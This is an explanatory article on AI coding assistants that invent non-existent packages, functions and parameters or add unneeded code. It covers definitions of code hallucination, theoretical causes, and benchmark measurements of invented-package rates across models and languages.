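# Invented Names and Unneeded Code from AI Coding Assistants, and Their Effect on Developer Trust

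## What counts as an invented name or unneeded code

AI coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, are programs that write and edit source code at a programmer's request. They run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Nearly all the code they write relies on other people's software. It loads a library, calls a function from it and passes some settings. Sometimes the assistant invents a plausible name for a library, function or setting that does not exist, which tends to break the program sooner or later. Assistants also write real code that the task doesn't need and that usually has no effect, such as a line that loads a library the rest of the file never uses.

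### Packages, functions and the ways code arrives

A function is a named piece of code that runs when other code calls it. Its parameters are the inputs it accepts, and a call can set them by name using keyword arguments. For example, `read_csv("sales.csv", nrows=10)` calls a function from the Python data library pandas and limits it to reading ten rows. Here `nrows` is a parameter and `nrows=10` is a keyword argument. A method is a function that belongs to a particular kind of object, and its name comes after the object and a dot, like `dropna` in `table.dropna()`.

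Functions are grouped into modules, which in the simplest case are single files of code. An `import` line loads a module so that the rest of the file can use its contents. A package is a bundle of modules that a developer installs by name, and a registry is a public store of packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install pandas` downloads pandas from PyPI and installs it. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm under a name that isn't taken.

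Assistants deliver code through completion, chat or agents. In completion, the assistant proposes code at the cursor in the editor, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. The usual technique is fill-in-the-middle completion, in which the model receives the code before and after the cursor and writes what belongs between them. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the dominant approaches in products such as Copilot and Cursor. Copilot also offers what GitHub calls next edit suggestions, which predict where the programmer will want to make the next change and propose it.

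In chat, the programmer asks in plain words and gets an explanation with code, often including an install command to copy. A coding agent does more of the work itself. GitHub lists an ask mode for questions, a plan mode for drafting an implementation plan and an agent mode for carrying out a task in Copilot's chat panel. GitHub says that in agent mode, Copilot picks the files to change, offers edits and terminal commands for the user's approval, and continues until the task is complete.

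How much a developer must do before trying to install an invented package therefore differs in each case. A completion usually contains only the import line, so someone still has to notice that the package is missing and try to install it. A chat answer may include an install command to paste. An agent may try the install itself after one click of approval, or without any approval if the developer lets it run commands freely.

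### Hallucination and error

Language models also write ordinary bugs, so a study that counts inventions needs a way to tell the two apart. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) defines a code error as a defect in a program whose algorithm and libraries all exist. It defines a code hallucination as code that relies on something made up or impossible, such as a module nobody has written or a claim that a theorem rules out. Its test is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it refers to.

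A wrong boundary in a quicksort, a standard sorting method, is an error rather than a hallucination, because quicksort is real and the program is still a quicksort after the boundary is corrected. Importing `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination because no such module exists, and debugging can't help until somebody replaces the import. The definition also covers code that names no missing library. In another example, the code is described as carrying out "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring" in polynomial time, meaning quickly even for very large numbers. Nobody has ever devised such a method, so the description is false however cleanly the code runs.

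Dasu and colleagues sort hallucinations by the earliest stage that would catch them. A syntactic hallucination would not parse as valid code. A semantic one parses but tries to install, import or call something that does not exist, and most invented names belong here. A factual one could compile and run, and the only false part is a comment, a function name or the accompanying explanation. Factual cases made up 43% of the 2,542 hallucinations they found in answers from 17 open-weight models, mostly answers to deliberately impossible requests. Looking up package names would catch none of these factual cases.

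Whether a package name counts as invented also depends on when it is checked, because someone may later publish a package with that name. Other hallucinations describe things that can never exist, such as a program that decides whether any other program will ever halt.

A real function used for the wrong purpose is a borderline case. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and a hallucination if the model's output includes a false claim about what the function does. This distinction leaves a fair amount to the labeller's judgement.

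Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a broad definition in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, covering plausible output that relies on fabricated, non-existent or "context-unsupported" elements. Their examples include a bubble sort where the user asked for a merge sort, a call to `torch.compile()` on a version of PyTorch too old to have it, and code that writes to a file without checking that the folder exists. Dasu and colleagues might agree about the bubble sort, at least if the code claims to be a merge sort. The other two look like errors by their test, since a developer could upgrade PyTorch or add the missing check without changing anything else.

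Gao and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from mistakes. They suggest that writing `pritn("Hello")` for `print("Hello")` is a mistake, while confidently calling a `calculateSquareRoot()` that the library does not contain is a hallucination. The distinction is intuitive but hard to apply. Python fails on both because neither name exists. They differ in how plausible the name looks and how confident the model was, but the model's confidence is not visible in the code. Gao and colleagues also classify wrong logic as a mistake in one place and logic violations as hallucinations in another.

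Erfanian and colleagues avoid such judgements by running the code. They recognise four kinds of hallucination, each with its own class of run-time error: an invented method, an invented parameter, an undefined variable and a non-existent import. They run every file twice, once with the correct code and once with a single name or argument altered, and keep the pair only if the correct version runs and the altered version raises the expected error. This leaves out faulty logic, outdated functions and anything else that fails without a distinctive error, so they call their benchmark a lower bound on how common hallucination is.

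Even this rule doesn't separate the cases perfectly. The printed example of an invented method replaces a call to `route` with a call to `endpoint`, which produces an error saying that `endpoint()` "got an unexpected keyword argument". Python raises that error only after it has found the function, so `endpoint` evidently exists and does a different job. That makes the example closer to misuse than to invention.

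*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on updating Android apps, uses a narrower rule. It counts a hallucination only when the model writes a symbol that is absent from the official documentation of the API, the set of names that a library offers to other programs. It classifies the wrong choice of a real method or constant as API misuse instead. In the paper's main example, a model uses a constant called `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist, and calls `setStreamType` on an object that has no such method. The second error also counts as a hallucination, although an older Android class does have a method with that name. A name is invented if it doesn't refer to anything at the point where the code uses it, even if it exists elsewhere.

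Because of these choices, a study that follows Gao and colleagues will report more hallucinations on the same code than one that counts a hallucination only when a particular run-time error occurs.

### Five faults in one file

The short Python file below should read a table of sales and print the first few rows. Assume that PyPI lists no package called `tablefixer_pro`.

```python
1   import math
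2   import pandas as pd
3   import tablefixer_pro
4
5   def monthly_report(path):
6       table = pd.read_csv(path, skip_empty=True)
7       table = table.remove_nulls()
8       table = tablefixer_pro.tidy(table)
9       return table.head(row_limit)
10
11  print(monthly_report("sales.csv"))
```

| Line | Fault | What appears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Invented package | "No matching distribution found" from pip, or `ModuleNotFoundError` from Python | At install if someone tries to install it, otherwise at import |
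| 6 | Invented keyword argument `skip_empty` | `TypeError` | When line 6 runs |
| 7 | Invented method `remove_nulls` | `AttributeError` | When line 7 runs |
| 9 | Undefined variable `row_limit` | `NameError` | When line 9 runs |
| 1 | Unused import | No error; a linter can warn | Never |

Python stops at the first error, so a programmer who runs the file sees only the error on line 3. After they fix it, the next run stops at line 6, the one after that at line 7, and so on. According to *Built-in Exceptions* in the Python documentation, `NameError` applies only to names that stand alone, like `row_limit`. A missing name after a dot, like `remove_nulls`, raises an `AttributeError`.

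Python also does not look up the names inside a function until the function runs. Without line 11, the faults on lines 6, 7 and 9 would raise no error, and in a larger program they could go unnoticed for months in a branch that handles a rare case. Compiled languages are stricter, and both Android inventions that Tileria and colleagues describe would stop the app from compiling.

By the perfect-debugger test, the invented package, method and keyword argument are all hallucinations, because a repair has to replace or remove them. `row_limit` is more arguable, because two different mistakes would produce the same code. If the assistant forgot to write `row_limit = 10`, a debugger only has to add that line. If the assistant assumed that another part of the program had already set the variable, the name is an invention like the others.

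An invented keyword argument does not always raise an error. Some Python functions accept any keyword and ignore the ones they do not recognise, so a made-up setting such as `safe_mode=True` can do nothing while the programmer believes that safe mode is on. Only 22 of the 374 Python samples in Erfanian and colleagues' benchmark involve an invented parameter, because they found few places in real code where one would raise a clean error.

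Python 3.15, released in October 2026, changes when some import errors appear. A programmer can now write `lazy import tablefixer_pro`, and Python won't load the module until the code first uses it. If the module is missing, the error also appears only at that point, according to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15*. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the feature, gives the example of a lazy import with a misspelt function name. The program prints "App started successfully" and "Processing data..." before it fails. A lazy import of an invented package would never fail if the code didn't use the package.

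The same release makes one kind of invented method easier to fix. When code uses JavaScript's method name to add an item to a list, as in `[1, 2, 3].push(4)`, Python's error message now suggests `.append`.

### Two kinds of spurious import

"Spurious import" could describe either line 1 or line 3 of that file. Line 3 is an invented import because the package it names doesn't exist. Line 1 is an unused import. It loads `math`, which comes with Python, but no later line uses it. Deleting line 1 doesn't affect the program, but deleting line 3 leaves line 8 broken because line 8 uses the missing package.

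Linters are static analysis tools that scan code for suspicious patterns without running it, and they can find unused imports. Pylint's *unused-import / W0611* check would flag line 1. By default it skips files called `__init__.py`, where an unused import can be justified because developers often import things there for the convenience of people who use the package. CodeQL's *Unused import*, a similar check, classes the problem as a recommendation and says to delete the line because it creates an unnecessary dependency and makes the code harder to read.

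An unneeded import takes time, because an ordinary import runs the module's top-level code even if nothing uses the module afterwards. It can also stop the program. If line 1 had imported a real plotting package that was not installed, the program would have failed with the same `ModuleNotFoundError` as for the invented one. That error alone therefore does not prove that an assistant made something up, since the package may be real but not installed, or it may be a private module from elsewhere in a company's code.

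Unneeded code also includes helper functions that nothing calls and checks for conditions that cannot occur. Such code is neither a hallucination nor an error, since everything it refers to exists and there is no bug to fix. Linters catch some of it, but whether a working function is unneeded depends on what the programmer wanted, which is often not written down in the code.

### Install names and import names

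In Python, the name a developer installs can differ from the name the code imports, which can distort counts of invented packages based on import lines. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* uses "distribution package" for what PyPI lists and "import package" for what appears in the code. The names usually match, as with numpy. But a developer installs the image library Pillow with `pip install Pillow` and imports from it with `from PIL import Image`, because Pillow began as an offshoot of an older library, PIL, and kept PIL's import name so that existing users could switch easily. The package attrs provides two import names, `attrs` and `attr`. PyPI does not enforce any link between the two kinds of name, and several packages can provide the same import name.

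The line `from Pillow import Image` fails even though Pillow is a real package. Erfanian and colleagues give it as an example of an import hallucination, but a researcher who looked up "Pillow" on PyPI would count it as genuine. A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake and count a valid import as invented because no package on PyPI shares its name. A careful count needs a record of which packages provide which import names. It also has to allow for pip treating `Awesome_Package` and `awesome-package` as the same name, whereas import names are case-sensitive.

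A suggested package can be wrong even if its name is on the registry. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, one model recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a pywfm package, but it dates from 2015 and wraps an unrelated machine-learning tool. The Python Packaging User Guide warns developers not to install `foo` just because they see `import foo`, since they may get the wrong package or a malicious one. Attackers can exploit this habit by registering names that models tend to invent, a practice known as slopsquatting.

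## Why models produce names that do not exist

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a long package name usually takes several. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. During pretraining, the model's developers train it on a huge body of text and code, adjusting it to give high probability to the token that came next at each point in that text. Neither pretraining nor generation includes looking up names in a package registry.

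Suppose a programmer wants faster routing in Express, a JavaScript web framework, and the model has already written `npm install express-`. Many npm packages have names made of a framework, a hyphen and a word for what the add-on does, so the model gives a high probability to words about routing. It might finish with `express-fastrouter`, which follows the convention but is one of the packages that Dasu and colleagues made up for their benchmark. `express-session` follows the same convention and is real. A model can only memorise which packages somebody has published, because no naming rule separates them from the invented ones.

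Dasu and colleagues found that models are much better at detecting a broken pattern than a package that doesn't exist. Their 17 models caught the problem in 86% of requests containing a misspelt package name, but wrote code for 94% of requests containing a correctly spelt fictional one. Larger models improved far more at recognising impossible tasks than at recognising non-existent packages. The requests themselves supplied the false names, so these results don't measure how often models make up names unprompted.

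### Writing a valid name and recognising one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, formalize the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts in a theorem. They compare writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. In this "Is-It-Valid" task, half the items are valid answers from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the task by labeling an answer valid whenever it assigns that answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

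Kalai and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how often a base model, meaning a model straight after pretraining, generates errors. It holds even if the training data contains no errors at all:

```
err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ
```

Here `err` is the probability that the model generates an error, `err_iiv` is the share of Is-It-Valid items that it labels wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those answers make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

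The proof covers the two ways to mislabel an answer. If an error is above the threshold, the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice its weight in the Is-It-Valid task. If valid answers are below the threshold, a calibrated model still gives the below-threshold region its full share of probability. The valid answers there can take up at most |V|/|E| of that share, so the rest goes to errors.

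Suppose there are 1,000 real packages and 99,000 plausible package names that nobody has published. The model has learned 500 of the real names well, and these account for 95% of package mentions in the training data. The other 500 account for 5% and are so rare that the model can't distinguish them from the unpublished names. A calibrated model therefore spreads 5% of its probability evenly over the 500 rare names and the 99,000 unpublished ones, so about 4.97% of its suggestions are packages that don't exist.

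The theorem gives a slightly lower figure, about 4.0%. The model wrongly rejects the 500 rare packages, which are 2.5% of the Is-It-Valid items, and labels everything else correctly. With δ at zero, the bound is therefore 2 × 2.5% − 1,000/99,000.

The model could avoid inventing names by moving that 5% to the 500 names it has learned. It would then never suggest a rare package, δ would rise to 5%, and the bound would fall below zero, so it would no longer imply that the model must invent names. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of this trade-off. In its tests of 16 models, those that recommended fewer different packages also tended to invent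 fewer.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. If 5% of package mentions in the training data were of packages mentioned only once, about 5% of further mentions would be of packages the model had never seen.

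The full theorem subtracts several corrections. One of them is large: (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million. If 5% of facts were seen only once in a million examples, the theorem would therefore guarantee nothing.

This account does not fit package names well. A widely used package appears in its documentation, in tutorials and in every file that imports it, so few of the packages that people ask about should appear only once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar puzzle in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though the titles of real ones also tend to appear many times. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result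 is only a lower bound and that the fault may lie in the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same may be true of packages, in which case the once-seen rule explains only a small part of the problem.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, re-examined a 2024 forerunner of this argument by Kalai and Santosh Vempala and proved that more training data alone isn't enough to cure hallucination. One bound in the earlier work becomes empty once the training data is large enough, which might suggest otherwise. The deciding quantity is innovation, their term for the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

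The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This fits package names poorly, because an unseen name that follows a popular convention is more likely to exist than one that doesn't. A model that has learned the conventions should therefore do better than the theory predicts, though it still can't identify which of many well-formed names somebody has published.

### Tests that reward guessing

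After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and answer accurately. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after this training partly because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix a problem in a real software project and the fix is graded by running software tests.

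In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy by having four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model but also removed some correct ones, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. When they deducted a point for each wrong answer, however, the remedy raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. They propose stating the penalty in the question, though they concede that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

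The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea of rewarded guessing isn't new, but the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem is. The argument that scoring rewards guessing is also weaker for code than for trivia. A fix that imports an invented package will usually fail its tests and score zero, the same as no fix at all. The scoring doesn't penalize such a guess, but it rewards the guess only if the package turns out to exist. Kalai and colleagues did not measure whether different scoring would change how often models invent packages.

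Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether given names were valid Python packages, a question very close to Is-It-Valid. Three of the models were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own output, compared with 50% for random guessing. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. So a model will often write a name that it would reject if asked about it separately, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the whole explanation.

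### Causes specific to code

Some invented names come from confusing a package's import name with its install name. In Python, for example, code imports `PIL`, but the package to install is Pillow. Most code files contain import lines but no install commands, so a model that copies an import name into an install command may request a package that doesn't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five recent models and found that they treat modules such as `@ember/service` as separate packages to install, although these modules come only inside the main package of Ember, a JavaScript web framework.

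This confusion does happen, but it is easy to overcount. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many correct import lines as inventions because of such mismatches, including 189 of the 1,394 supposed inventions by Claude Haiku 4.5. Churilov removed these from the latest version, but kept any name that also appeared in an install command.

A model can also blend two real names. The invented npm name `react-codeshift` combines parts of the real names `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. None of these researchers counted blends, but Spracklen and colleagues measured how many single-character edits separate each invented Python name from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, so most were not simple misspellings, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. Many of these names could be blends, since `react-codeshift` is five edits from one of its sources and six from the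 other. But a name the model made up from scratch could be just as far from any real package.

Spracklen and colleagues tested two other explanations directly:

- **Names from other languages.** Of 76,489 invented Python names, 6,705 (8.7%) were real JavaScript packages on npm. Eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. Some of the npm matches are probably coincidences, because npm held about five million packages at the time.
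- **Deleted packages.** A model could have learned a name from old code before the package disappeared from PyPI. Only 133 of the invented names (0.17%) matched a deleted package, so this explains almost nothing.

Outdated knowledge matters more for functions than for deleted packages. In 2023, for example, pandas removed its `DataFrame.append` method, but years of older code still use it. A model trained on that code may write a call that no longer works. Gao and colleagues list mismatched library versions among the causes of code hallucination, but their review doesn't measure how many cases they explain. Models may also invent names because they don't know about packages released after their training. Spracklen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. All 16 models they tested invented more packages when the questions concerned recent topics, by about 10% on average.

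If a company's internal library was never in the training data and the assistant can't see its files, the model can only guess names from naming conventions. It may call `get_user_by_id` when the company's function is `fetch_account`. Gao and colleagues say that hallucinations are more likely with private code, which is very plausible, but again they give no measurement.

When Spracklen and colleagues added descriptions of relevant, real packages to each prompt, the share of invented packages fell from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama and from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek. Missing information is therefore a cause, but both models still invented many packages even when the prompt included real alternatives. Spracklen and colleagues call the precise underlying causes an open question.

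### Why sampling noise is not the main cause

Most assistants choose tokens with some randomness, so an invented name could be the result of chance. The temperature setting controls this randomness. At zero, the software almost always takes the most probable token. Always taking it is called greedy decoding. If chance caused most invented names, they should nearly disappear at zero and, at higher settings, differ from one attempt to the next.

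In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, models still invented packages at the lowest temperature, and blocking improbable tokens slightly raised the rate of invention. When the researchers repeated prompts that had already produced an invented name, the same name came back in all ten attempts in about four cases out of ten. A name needs a probability of about 93% on each attempt to have even a 50% chance of appearing in all ten. Spracklen and colleagues infer that greedy decoding would still produce fictitious packages, although they did not test this separately.

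Greedy decoding can make an unlikely name certain. Suppose a model gives `pandas` a 40% probability and splits the other 60% among many names starting with `data`. Greedy decoding picks `data` and then the most likely ending. If that ending has a 15% chance of following `data`, the whole name has a probability of only 9%, but the model will write it every time.

Randomness still plays a part. Almost as many of the invented names never came back in the ten repeats, and very high temperatures sharply increased the rate of invention. But remedies that compare two answers and abstain if they differ can miss a stable error, since both answers may contain the same invented package.

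### Why different companies' models invent the same names

Churilov found that all five models, which came from four companies, invented some of the same names. He offers two conjectures about why. One is that the models share training data, since companies collect much of the same public text. If tutorials refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, several models may learn the same mistake. The other is that models apply the same naming conventions too broadly, as with the Ember modules. Either way, one company's later training would not remove the name from its competitors' models.

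DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of the 1,005 different names they invented between them, but Churilov says he cannot tell whether shared training data or similar naming habits caused the overlap. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, overlapped only about half as much. In older tests by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, even though several of the models came from the same families and presumably had similar training data. Shared training data alone evidently doesn't make models invent the same names. Searching the training data for the shared names would be a more direct test, but the companies don't publish that data.

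## Benchmark measurements of invented packages

To measure how often models invent packages, researchers send them a fixed set of programming requests, collect the package names from the answers and look each name up in a registry. They report either the mention-level rate, which is the share of all package references that are invented, or the generation-level rate, which is the share of all answers that contain at least one invented package. If 100 answers contain 60 package references, and three of those are invented, each in a different answer, the mention-level rate is 5% and the generation-level rate is 3%. If every answer mentioned several packages, the generation-level rate would usually be higher.

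### The 2024 baseline

Later studies borrow much of their method, and sometimes their requests, from Spracklen and colleagues. Half of that study's requests came from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. For each of 240 topic tags, the researchers took the 20 most upvoted questions from 2023 and the top 20 from earlier years. For the other half, they had the language model Llama 2 70B turn descriptions of popular PyPI and npm packages into coding tasks. Sixteen models answered the Python requests and 14 of them also answered the JavaScript ones, which produced 576,000 code samples.

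Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers needed another way to identify the packages. They gave each sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code needed. They also asked the model which packages the original task would require. Most of the names they counted therefore come from lists the models wrote on request, not from the code itself. A developer might ask roughly the same questions after an import fails, but each question also gives the model another chance to invent a package.

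The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases (19.7%), the name was missing from lists of PyPI and npm packages dated January 10, 2024. These cases included 205,474 distinct names. Invented names made up 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% by open models. The commercial models were three from OpenAI, including GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest rate in the study at 3.59%. The small DeepSeek 1B had the lowest rate among open models, at 13.63%. The rate was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

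The ten-repeat test described earlier covered four of the models and 500 Python requests that had already produced an invented package. Of the original invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten attempts, 39% in none, about 3% in exactly one, and about 15% in two to nine. Names that a model invents often were more likely to get into the sample, so the persistent names are probably less than 43% of all the names a model might invent. They are still the most useful to an attacker, who can find them by asking the model a few times.

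### Programming language and model size

In *Importing Phantoms* (2025), Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues added a third language, Rust, whose packages are called crates. They combined seven ways of phrasing a request with 13 tasks and repeated each combination five times, so each of their 11 models gave 455 answers per language. They used the generation-level rate, which averaged 14.7% for JavaScript, 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust. Rates varied widely between models. One Llama-based model from Nvidia invented a package in one of its 455 JavaScript answers (0.22%), while IBM's Granite 3.0 did so in 46% of its Python answers.

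These rates aren't comparable with the 2024 baseline, even apart from the different denominator. Krishna and colleagues also counted a package as invented if it was registered after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have learned about it. That is a reasonable way to study what models know, but it counts some packages that a developer could have installed without trouble. The study also used only thirteen tasks, some of them highly specialised, such as configuring a particular Realtek network chip. A different selection could easily have changed the averages.

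Larger models tended to invent fewer packages, with a correlation of −0.59 between the rate of invention and the logarithm of model size. There were clear exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which invented packages in 26% of its Python answers, compared with only 5% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The rate correlated more strongly (−0.79) with the score on HumanEval, a standard test of short programming problems. Models made especially for coding did worse on average than general ones.

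Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that size had a more consistent effect among small open models, which people can run on their own computers. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to list useful packages for 4,000 tasks in four languages. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model's mention-level rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one's. The best of the eight, Mistral 7B, still invented 16% of the packages it named, and the worst, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, invented 48%.

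Their results also show that a few long answers can dominate a rate calculated over all mentions. In Rust, the small Qwen model named almost 11 packages per request, and 63% of the mentions were invented. When the researchers calculated the invented share for each request and then averaged over requests, they got 40%, evidently because the model invented a larger share of the names in its longer lists.

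### Five models from 2025 and 2026

The most careful measurement so far is Churilov's replication of the 2024 study. In late April 2026 he sent the original requests once to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and collected 199,840 answers. He describes all five as frontier models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. He took package names from install commands and import lines in the answers rather than asking the models to list packages.

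In November 2026, for the fourth version of the paper, he checked the names against the live registries. He used two lookup services for PyPI and two for npm, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if both services agreed in both rounds. He had committed to this plan beforehand. The results replace the figures in the three earlier versions.

| Model | Invented, share of mentions | Answers with an invented package | Same, Python only | Same, JavaScript only | Refusals |
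|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% | 0.69% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% | 0.60% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% | 1.11% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 0.81% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 31.51% |

The share of answers is lower than the share of mentions because many answers named no package. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, mentioned packages about 30,000 times in almost 40,000 answers.

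GPT-5.4-mini is the worst model by one measure and the best by the other. For almost a third of the requests, it refused or returned no usable code, and such responses can't contain an invented package. Excluding them would raise its generation-level rate from 2.15% to about 3.1%, above the equivalent figures for Haiku (2.4%) and DeepSeek (2.7%). Churilov ran this model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so a developer using it normally might see different rates.

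DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, falls within the range of the commercial models, so the earlier gap between open and commercial models has closed at least in this case. Haiku invented slightly fewer packages than the larger Sonnet, though larger models usually invent fewer. Churilov has no explanation for this. He had earlier suggested that extended reasoning helped Haiku, but withdrew the idea after finding that his code had never switched it on.

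Churilov concludes that these models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024. The lowest rates in the two studies are almost identical, at 3.63% and 3.59%, but they are not directly comparable because the studies counted names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly counted names from lists that the models wrote on request, while Churilov counted names from the code and install commands and then removed several kinds of false alarm. A safer conclusion is that two years of progress have not eliminated the problem.

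#### Why Python now looks worse

All five models invented more packages in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. The share of answers with invented packages was at least about five times as high in Python. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which are less uniform.

The way researchers collect the names might matter just as much. Krishna and colleagues also took names from import lines, and their older models already did worse in Python than in JavaScript on average. Djire and colleagues asked for lists of packages, as in the 2024 study, and their eight models averaged 22% for Python and 23% for JavaScript. So the reversal may not reflect a change in the models. Testing this would require running both methods on the same answers.

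#### Which requests and which names

The models invented packages more often for tasks written by a language model than for Stack Overflow questions. Pooled over the five models, the mention-level rates were 4.8% and 5.4% for the two sets of model-written tasks, and 2.3% and 3.1% for the two sets of questions. Churilov thinks the model-written tasks differ more from the models' training data. These tasks may also call for specialised packages more often, because each was written from the description of one particular package.

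In both pairs, the "recent" set has the higher figure. The recent material dates from 2023, so it is unlikely to have been new to models released in late 2025 and 2026. These topics and packages may be less well known than the all-time favourites. If so, popularity may explain part of the recency effect in the 2024 study.

The five models, which come from several companies, invented 2,282 distinct names. All five invented the same 104, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These shared names are under 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a registered package. The registries are now so full that 81 of the 104 are within two characters of one, so closeness to a real name is less informative than it once was.

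Churilov no longer prints invented names that an outsider could register, but he gives some harmless examples. When asked to set up the monitoring toolkit OpenTelemetry, Haiku loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't exist, and on the next line the real package `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. The invented name is harmless because nobody outside the project can publish under the `@opentelemetry/` prefix. Evidence from the registries is needed to show whether anyone registers the available names.

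### What careful checking removed

The earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported mention-level rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, although the answers themselves had not changed. For Haiku, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, for these reasons:

- **Import names.** The largest group was the 189 mentions from correct import lines, described earlier.
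- **Old package lists.** Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed when Haiku named them. The earlier versions had used lists from 2025, which lacked anything newer.
- **Impossible names.** No registry would accept 44 of the mentions as package names, for example because they contained spaces. They were mostly debris from the program that extracted the names.
- **Other cases.** The remaining 12 were 11 names whose status he couldn't settle and one spelling variant of a real package.

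The effect on distinct names was larger. Of the 3,445 names in the earlier count, 2,282 remained. The list of names shared by all five models also shrank, from a reported 127 to 104, and 26 names dropped out because they came only from correct import lines. The reported 127 was wrong even by the old method, which gives 139 on the stored data.

Looking the names up later can cause the opposite error. By November 2026, 25 of the invented names had become real packages, registered after the models produced them. If Churilov had only checked whether each name existed in November, he would have counted these as genuine. He compared registration dates with the time of each answer and kept them in the count of invented names.

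Churilov's counts probably still contain errors in both directions. His table of import names covers only about 1,157 common cases, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions. His program also reads only the first package in each `pip install` command and ignores other installers such as uv and yarn, so it misses some real inventions.

Other studies have had similar trouble with modules that come with Python, such as `os` and `json`. These aren't on PyPI, so a simple lookup marks them as invented. Djire and colleagues found that this mistake would have raised their invented-package rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3% at ordinary settings, and by up to 9.4 percentage points with one of the defences they tested. Churilov checked for such modules among his candidates and found none.

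The high rates for Rust may be due even more to how invented crates were counted. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 Rust tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Of 48,494 crate references, 22.23% didn't match any crate on their list of known crates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.2%, which is still more than three times its rate in Churilov's test.

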